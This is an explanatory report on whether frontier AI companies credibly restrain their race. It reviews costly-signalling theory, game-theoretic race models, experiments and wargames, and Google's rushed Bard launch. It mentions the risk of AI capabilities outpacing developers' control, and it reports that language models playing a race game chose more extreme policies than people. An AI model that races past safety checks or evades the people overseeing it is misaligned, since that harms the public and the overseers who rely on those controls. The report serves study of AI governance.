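# Do technology leaders credibly restrain the generative AI race?

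## What restraint means and how an outsider can test it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code and other material in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, a small group of American companies has competed to build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, and to get them to customers first. Several of these companies' leaders also think the technology could do enormous harm. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. These executives have a reason to hold back, but also a very large financial reason not to. Judging whether they do hold back requires a definition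 of restraint as well as facts about what they have done.

### The companies, their leaders and the prize

Seven companies matter most at the end of 2026. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei founded with other former OpenAI employees and now runs, makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Alphabet, Google's parent, builds the Gemini models in its Google DeepMind unit. Demis Hassabis gave up running that unit in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer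 of Grok. Microsoft, under Satya Nadella, and Amazon, under Andy Jassy, also build models, but their investments in the specialist developers and the computing power they sell them matter at least as much.

The companies compete for users, staff and capital, and success with one tends to bring the others. Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Google still lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, and Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on news of the reshuffle, as Nolan reported. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has been motivating the staff, as he did after ChatGPT's launch, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

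### Why speed can raise risk

Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and builds safeguards to block such help. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who copies them has the model. This work takes time and occupies skilled people who could be building the next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a month of extra testing can use up a good part of a lead, and each company has a motive to test a little less than it would without competitors. People in the field call the result a race to the bottom.

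In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) added a newer worry that AI's capabilities could grow faster than its makers' ability to understand and control it, because AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Amodei is not neutral, since he runs one of the competitors, but the mechanism he describes does not depend on his word.

Slowing down does not automatically make AI safer, though. Amodei also argued that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He asks what people would do with the extra time from any slowdown, and he worries that a company or country with worse safeguards may take the place of one that stops. Both points affect how to define restraint. A delay sacrifices something, and it may protect no one if nobody uses it for safety work.

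### Three questions that people often merge

Restraint involves three separate questions: whether a leader can restrain their own company, whether they do, and whether they can restrain their rivals. An answer to one provides very little evidence about the other two.

Whether a leader can exercise restraint depends on power and incentives inside the firm. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found a public benefit corporation. Nolan reported that Dean told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company lets his team make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. The remark implies that even the most senior people at a public company have less freedom to make such decisions. A leader may also have the power to exercise restraint and never use it, so only a record of decisions can show whether they do.

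A company's effect on its rivals is a separate question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic can improve its competitors by example, in what he calls a race to the top. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the example works best when the company setting it is in front, and that being in front speeds up everyone else. A company could therefore make real sacrifices and still speed up the race as a whole.

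Leaders can also press for limits on another company's product, which differs from accepting limits on their own, whatever their reasons. The Information reported, for example, that Jassy had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the Trump administration cracked down.

### Restraint and other kinds of delay

Restraint here means giving up speed, capability or revenue that a firm could have had, in order to lower risk to others. A slowdown does not count if the firm had no real option to go faster, or if it slowed down for some other reason.

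Many delays do not meet both parts of the definition. In August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June launch target. Nolan reported the delay, along with a run of senior departures, as a sign of trouble, and nothing in the account suggests that Google was holding the model back out of caution. A delay caused by a chip shortage is not restraint either, because a company that cannot run a model for millions of users gives up nothing by not releasing it.

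Government orders are the other common case. At the end of June 2026, the US Department of Commerce lifted restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). While those restrictions were in force, the decision to withhold the models was not Anthropic's. *The Deferral Trap* recounts an earlier case in which it was. In April, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a developer's report on a model's safety and capabilities) for Claude Mythos Preview, but gave only selected partners access because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release. The two episodes look alike to customers, but only the April one could count as restraint.

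### Credible promises and cheap talk

Restraint concerns what a company does, and a promise of restraint is credible when outsiders have reason to think the company will keep it once doing so becomes expensive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which is about governments, notes that game theorists use a stricter condition, under which it must be rational to keep the promise when the moment comes.

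Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or break without consequence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, is close to cheap talk. The signatories promised layers of internal control, outside audits and board oversight, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding", in Basu's account. Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. The companies gave up almost nothing by signing, and they would lose some reputation by breaking it only if somebody noticed and minded.

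A costly signal, the opposite of cheap talk, is an act that a firm would find too expensive to imitate if it lacked the intention it professes. The idea comes from economics and from the study of war and diplomacy. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied it to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief defines costly signals more loosely, as statements or actions for which senders will pay a price if they back down. That definition fits only some of the brief's own cases, since some signals cost the same whether or not the sender backs down.

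### Four ways to pay for a promise

The four kinds of signal in the CSET brief match those in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which classifies signals by whether the sender's loss comes now or later and whether it depends on the sender keeping the promise. The AI examples below are from the brief.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the bill? | AI example |
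|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks the promise pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or in a stream | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: a sender who keeps the promise recovers some of the money | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

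Reducible costs are the least intuitive. Quek's example, as Patell and Guest relate it, is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is willing to fight. The shelters cost money at once, and the government recovers some of their value only if war comes. Similarly, a developer that pays for interpretable models spends the money upfront, but recovers more of it if it later develops AI carefully, because such models are easier to check.

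Real cases combine different kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot in 2022 as an installment cost, and compared it favorably with OpenAI's conduct around GPT-4. The comparison later contributed to a quarrel inside OpenAI, where Toner sat on the board. A delay does lose revenue in installments, but a company can stop the losses by ending the delay early, and it can also dismiss its outside evaluators. Quek observes that such a signal may need the support of tied hands, for instance a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

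Quek also ran experiments on which signals people find convincing, using scenarios about international politics. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a large difference to credibility when the cost was high but none when it was low. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. The results suggest that a small sacrifice makes a company little more credible than a press release would, but the experiments measured what observers believed, not whether the senders of costly signals kept their word.

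A company gains some benefit, *B*, if outsiders believe its promise, and signaling that promise has some cost, *c*. An insincere company will copy the signal whenever its *B* is larger than its *c*. So the signal separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if *c* is below *B* for the sincere company and above *B* for the insincere one. A sunk cost may be the same for both. Patell and Guest argue that when a state is about to gain overwhelming power through AI, *B* is larger for an aggressive state than for a peaceful one, because reassured rivals leave it free to strike later. The aggressive state will therefore accept any sunk or installment cost that a peaceful state would.

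Some of this carries over to companies. Trust brings a company customers, recruits and perhaps lighter regulation, whether or not it plans to keep its promise. But a company still answers to courts and customers, as an all-powerful state would not, so tied hands should hold it better. Patell and Guest's other worry, that intentions change when the people in charge change, applies fully to companies. For example, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai are now responsible for keeping whatever Hassabis promised as head of Google DeepMind.

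### Four tests

Four tests follow from all this, and they apply to every company in the same way, whatever its reputation.

One test of restraint is how much the company gave up compared with what it could have had, which is usually hard to see. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 for fear of starting an arms race, as NDTV reported, and that the choice lost it the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday. He may well be right, but he made the decision himself and is estimating sales that never happened. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may count costs differently from governments, so what an official sees as a sacrifice may be an ordinary business expense to the firm.

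*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats whether outsiders can check restraint as a matter of fakeability, meaning how hard it is to signal restraint successfully without practicing it. A blog post about rigorous testing is easy to fake, but harder when embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, can look at the tests and publish what they find. Outsiders also see a skewed sample, since companies announce the sacrifices that flatter them and may never mention a project they dropped.

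One test of restraint is whether it lasts once a rival moves. A promise kept while the company is comfortably ahead, or while nobody else has a comparable product, has not yet been tested in this way. When Anthropic amended a core safety principle amid growing competition, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). The timing matters whether or not she is right about the motive.

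An outsider can check whether apparent restraint has a simpler explanation. Late chips, poor results, legal orders and publicity can all lead to actions that look like caution. If one of these was present, the episode is weak evidence of restraint, because the company would probably have done the same thing without any concern for safety. Safety may still have played a part, since people often act for several reasons at once.

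To see how the tests of restraint interact, suppose a developer named Halden finishes a model in March and announces that it will wait ten weeks to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Halden expects the model to earn $15 million a week, so the delay appears to cost $150 million. An independent laboratory gets access in the first week and later publishes its results. Outsiders can then confirm that the model existed and that the weapon tests took place, but not that the sales forecast was honest. In the fourth week a rival releases a similar model. Halden still waits the full ten weeks, and so far it has done well.

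Then a supplier's accounts show that the chips Halden needed to serve the model to the public arrived only at the end of the eighth week. Halden could not have released the model before then, so only two weeks of the delay were voluntary, at a cost of $30 million. The rival's launch did not test Halden's restraint either, because Halden could not have responded in the fourth week. Its executives may have meant every word of the announcement, but a company with no interest in safety might also spend $30 million to look careful.

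## What models and simulations of a race predict

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination should be difficult if each firm wants it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers several answers. Some of these answers conflict, mostly because the models behind them start from different assumptions.

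### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are racing to build a very capable AI system, and each must choose between safe and fast development. The numbers here are illustrative. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If both firms make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast firm beats a safe one 80% of the time. A fast winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a safe winner has a 5% chance. If there is a disaster, each firm loses *L*, whichever firm caused it. The winner keeps the prize even if there is a disaster.

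When one firm is fast and the other safe, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%, or 17%. Each firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of disaster times *L*.

| Choices | Expected payoff | *L* = 100 | *L* = 500 | *L* = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 − 0.05*L* | 45 | 25 | −25 |
| Fast against a safe rival | 80 − 0.17*L* | 63 | −5 | −175 |
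| Safe against a fast rival | 20 − 0.17*L* | 3 | −65 | −235 |
| Both fast | 50 − 0.2*L* | 30 | −50 | −250 |

Against a safe rival, going fast adds 30 to a firm's expected prize and raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 17%. Caution is better if the loss from disaster, *L*, exceeds 250, the point at which 0.12*L* equals 30. Against a fast rival, going fast also adds 30 but raises the chance of disaster only from 17% to 20%, because the rival has already created most of the danger. Caution is then better only if *L* exceeds 1,000.

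These two thresholds divide the game into three regions. Below 250, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by choosing speed whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both chose safety. Between 250 and 1,000, they face an assurance game, in which each does best by matching its rival. Above 1,000, each does best by choosing safety whatever its rival does. The thresholds are 2.5 times and 10 times the prize, so a more valuable prize pushes firms toward racing even if the technology becomes no more dangerous.

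A believed promise changes the outcome only in the middle region. If *L* is 100, a firm that is certain its rival will be safe earns 63 by going fast and 45 by being safe, so it would exploit the rival's promise by going fast. If *L* is 1,500, the firm will be safe even without a promise. But if *L* is 500 and the rival is safe, the firm earns 25 by being safe too and loses 5 by going fast.

In the middle region, the firm should choose safety if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above (1,000/*L* − 1)/3. This threshold is 78% when *L* is 300, 33% when *L* is 500 and 4% when *L* is 900. Leaders who think a disaster would be very damaging can therefore cooperate with rivals they hardly trust.

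Talk alone may still not create enough trust. When *L* is 500, a firm that secretly plans to go fast loses 5 if its rival is safe and 50 if its rival is fast, so it wants its rival to slow down just as much as an honest firm does and will make the same promise. A costly signal could help by raising the rival's confidence above one third.

In the prisoner's dilemma region, firms need a penalty instead. With *L* at 100, a firm gains 18 by going fast against a safe rival and 27 by going fast against a fast one. A penalty of more than 18 for breaking a promise would deter a firm that expects its rival to keep its own promise, and a penalty of more than 27 would deter a firm whatever it expects. This is the tied-hands mechanism, and it works only if the penalty is large enough and somebody imposes it.

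### Which region the firms are in

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks) is not in a racer's own interest, because it increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race. The paper uses a payoff matrix to set out the common reading of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, which it argues against. If the paper is right, the real contest is outside the lowest region, and reassurance could do some good.

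*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe falls equally on every player and cancels out of the comparison that determines when firms invest, so even an enormous loss doesn't deter them. The loss doesn't cancel in the two-firm game, because a firm that chooses safety makes the disaster less likely. If the chance of disaster were 20% whatever the firms chose, *L* would drop out there too, and moving fast would always be the better choice. The two models therefore differ on whether one firm's caution reduces the risk when someone will build the technology anyway.

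Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a more practical list of what matters. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. They describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies would prefer a safer industry but competition gives each of them a reason to underinvest in safety. Cooperation becomes more likely, they argue, under five conditions:

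- Developers trust one another.
- They gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A firm that cooperates alone loses little.
- A firm that exploits another's cooperation gains little.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

How much a lone cooperator loses and a lone defector gains can greatly change the results. If a fast firm in the two-firm game beats a safe one 60% of the time instead of 80%, and nothing else changes, the thresholds fall from 250 and 1,000 to about 111 and 167. Safety becomes the best choice over a far wider range of *L*, and the range in which promises matter almost disappears. The results therefore depend on how much time a developer saves by cutting its testing short, which a company could work out from its own records.

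Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that this may be false. Later entrants can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh the pioneer's. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They present this as a worst case that they do not believe, and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Finally, they caution that the race may have no finish line. Firms in a perpetual race still have reason to hurry, but losing a month is less serious if the next month offers another chance.

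### More competitors and more information

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete, and the race ends when one of them builds the first true AI. The paper assumes this AI would be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions subtract directly from speed. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

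A team receives a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *s* × *e*. The extra chance of disaster lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. At equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, the expected gain and loss are equal, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls with more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*). It rises with *μ*, because capability then matters more to who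 wins and cutting safety adds less to a team's chances.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
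| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Competition causes most of the risk in this example, but halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. Extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

Information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A leader that knows its lead, *Δ*, sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is enmity. At that level, the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to overtake. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 means safety of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. When enmity and *μ* are both low, however, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

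Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger, but through a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and each firm devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter. Above a critical market size, firms continue to race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. The same thing happens in the two-firm game when *L* is 500. If both firms are fast, each expects to lose 50, but a firm that quit while its rival stayed fast would expect to lose 100, because it would still face the risk of disaster without any chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

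According to the Chicago account, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In the lowest region of the two-firm game, however, a believed promise changes nothing. The results differ because the Chicago account lets firms divide their resources between speed and safety in any proportion. A rival that would never become completely safe may still shift some money to safety when the pressure eases. All-or-nothing games like the two-firm one can therefore understate what a single restrained firm achieves.

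The model also suggests that a firm may support industry-wide regulation for a selfish reason, because the rules spare it from sacrificing safety to keep pace. A chief executive's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the firm is willing to slow down alone. Restricting resources can also backfire. When there are few competitors, giving each firm more resources can make AGI both safer and earlier, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety.

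By late 2026, economists had largely stopped arguing about whether competition causes underinvestment in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the mechanism familiar and focuses on measuring its size. The paper applies its own model to the White House Accord.

### Firms that can respond

Real companies watch each other and can change course, but the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and never see a rival react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that choose a development speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

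The result has the same three regions as the simple game. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The "effective hazard" summarizes the danger of racing as a single constant rate. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these thresholds, either can occur, depending on what each firm expects of the other. This middle range has width (1 − *g*)*β*, so it is wider when a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit faster.

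One of the paper's examples shows that restraint can fail even when a firm would lose little by it. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the example uses an effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader slows down while its rival catches up, and both then race, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down alone costs the leader only 1.5%, but a firm that maximizes profit will still refuse to do it. If the rival responded by pacing too, both would be better off than in a race.

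Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favor pacing in this model. The result about safety progress rests on the questionable assumption that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If Amodei is right that safety researchers need capable models to study, slowing capabilities would also slow safety progress, and a pause would help less than the model implies. Another assumption, that firms count only their lost profits, makes pacing look harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh note that it would be easier if firms also cared about harm to society.

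Their firms can also restrain each other by threatening to race if the other does, but only if they detect cheating soon enough. If a new model stays inside the company for some time before release, a firm that abandons pacing can build up a lead of (1 − *g*) times that delay before its rival notices. In the middle region, pacing can survive a short delay but may collapse under a longer one. Embedded evaluators who report on internal progress would shorten the delay. In the low-hazard region they would make no difference, because the firms would race even if they could see all of each other's progress.

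Information is dangerous in Armstrong's model and useful in Fudenberg and Koh's, mainly because firms in the latter can respond to what they learn. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports a result between the two, in which public knowledge of capabilities generally reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. The kind of race therefore determines whether companies would be wise to reveal their capabilities to rivals, for instance by publishing perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text.

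*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. Somewhat faster detection can then make things worse, because each firm would like its rival to stop first and loses less by waiting when it can monitor the rival better. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore fail to help even if complete transparency would work.

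### Pledges with and without penalties

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and various co-authors have studied the race with evolutionary game theory. The firms in their models copy strategies that earn more, and occasionally try one at random, rather than working out the best strategy in advance. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe developer pays a cost *c* in each round and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids the cost and advances at a speed *s* greater than 1. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) assumes that a setback or disaster becomes more likely with each safety step the winner skipped.

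The results depend on how much faster developers can move by skipping safety measures and how likely disaster is. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) identifies a range of conditions in which unsafe behavior spreads even though everyone would be better off with safe behavior, and concludes that only these conditions call for regulation. Punishing every unsafe developer can reduce social welfare in some short races, because it also discourages fast innovation whose benefits exceed its risks.

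*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes penalizing only developers who join a binding safety agreement and then violate it. Developers choose whether to join, and either their peers or an institution imposes the penalty. In the model, this produces socially beneficial outcomes throughout the short races it covers, without over-regulating the harmless ones.

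This result is encouraging for voluntary commitments in general, but not for the ones AI companies usually make, because it requires someone to notice violations and penalize them. A non-binding document like the White House Accord does not guarantee that. Han's early model also assumes that the unsafe developer bears the risk. A company whose mistake would mostly hurt other people has less reason to be careful than these simulated firms.

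### Experiments with people

Few experiments have tested whether people in a race behave as the models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Each ran an imaginary company in a race against one other person. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

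A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people facing the 90% maximum would play more safely than those facing 60%, but both groups chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behavior.

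The game's mathematics may partly explain why the prediction failed. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the sole equilibrium would be unsafe play when the maximum risk is below about 52% and safe play when it is above about 92%. Between those thresholds, both would be equilibria. The 60% and 90% groups were both in this range, where a player's best choice depends on the other player and a change in the risk need not change behavior much.

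The rival's previous move seemed to matter more. In one of the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. But the researchers looked for this pattern after their predictions had failed, and the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis they had registered beforehand. The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker still. It depended on the players' previous moves and was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

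The experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond to reckless rivals by becoming reckless themselves. It is much weaker evidence about executives, who have far more at stake and know their rivals personally. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who won, so nobody had to decide whether to put a third party at risk, which is the central moral question in the real race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with language models as players and reports that the leading models followed more extreme policies than people did, so they can't easily replace human subjects.

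*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of radically transformative AI, is a more realistic but less controlled exercise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies. On each turn they choose policies and which AI research to pursue, and they can keep either secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes.

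Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk, and four were for groups from AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 games included some people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. They knew the subject much better than the online participants, but they were not a random sample of executives.

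In the simulations, a race between the technology companies almost always developed when research was public. Company teams stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Deception was common. In one case, the Microsoft team signed a treaty that barred it from advancing AI capabilities until safety research was complete, then kept advancing them in secret. Good endings almost always required competitors to coordinate, but a government usually had to impose cooperation, either by partnering with the companies or by nationalizing them.

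It is hard to know how much of this came from the players. The facilitators had helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They say they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the race is poor evidence about human nature. The gap between what company teams told governments and what they did internally is more interesting, because the published description of the rules doesn't seem to require it. However, players had no careers or reputations to lose by lying.

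### What leaders believe and how far ahead they are

All of these models need an estimate of how much a disaster would harm the firms, and nobody can observe what a chief executive believes about that. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei don't show what they believe. In the two-firm game, both firms prefer joint safety to a joint race at every positive value of *L*, so a leader in any of the three regions could sincerely say that a universal pause would be better. It would be more revealing to ask leaders what they would do if every rival had already paused and they were free to continue.

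*L* also depends on whose losses a leader counts. Shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. If the company is worth about as much as the prize, a leader who counts only shareholders' losses has an *L* near 100 and is in the prisoner's dilemma. A leader who gives full weight to the lives of strangers may have an *L* in the thousands.

Even a very high *L* does not guarantee restraint if the leader thinks their own firm is safer than its rival. Suppose a leader faces a fast rival whose AI would cause a disaster 20% of the time, but believes their own firm could go just as fast with a risk of only 10%. In this case, going fast reduces the overall chance of disaster from 17% to 15%, because it makes the more dangerous firm less likely to win. Going fast is then the better choice at every value of *L*, and the more the leader fears a disaster, the stronger the case for racing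 becomes. An outsider could not tell from the decision alone whether the executive was reckless or frightened.

The models' predictions also depend on how far apart the firms are. In Armstrong's public-information case at maximum enmity, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries choosing between a race and a complete pause, adds that a front-runner confident of victory may race where an uncertain one would not. Outsiders can measure a lead only by comparing the systems that companies have released. A developer's best system may be unannounced, and its competitors may also be guessing at the size of the lead.

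## Products launched in answer to a rival

In most of the race models, a firm cuts its precautions if a rival is moving fast and the prize is large enough. Product launches are one way to check whether real companies do this. For each launch, an outsider would want to know what the rival did, how many days passed, which safety step the company shortened or skipped, who says so, and how the company replied. The dates are usually easy to find, but it is much harder to show that one launch caused another, because companies work on a model for months before they announce it.

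### Bing and Bard

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google already had similar technology. It had announced a chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people cited in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times report. Google may have been showing restraint, but it may also have feared embarrassment, since Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after users prompted it to produce racist replies.

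Google abandoned its caution after a rival succeeded. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), its agenda changed over nine days, when Sundar Pichai decided to prepare a slate of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives who discussed product safety, to fast-track AI projects. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, recalled to her staff that Walker had asked the executives for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some of them answered that they would maintain safety standards.

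Google lowered at least one of its standards for releasing products. It scored products on their readiness for the public, and in December Gennai told her group that 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. Child safety still required 100%. The figures come from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, and that Meta employees were also urging their company to approve AI projects faster.

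Pichai announced Bard, Google's chatbot, in February 2023, one day before Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal forum, according to gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*. One employee who tested Bard wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch Bard.

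In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21, which was 111 days after ChatGPT appeared.

Gennai disputes part of this account. She said reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes in their document and added further risks. A group of senior leaders then made the decision. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. Even in Gennai's version, the people who had studied the risks could not stop the product. The evidence is unusually good for a story like this, and includes internal messages, a recording and Gennai's acknowledgment that she edited the review.

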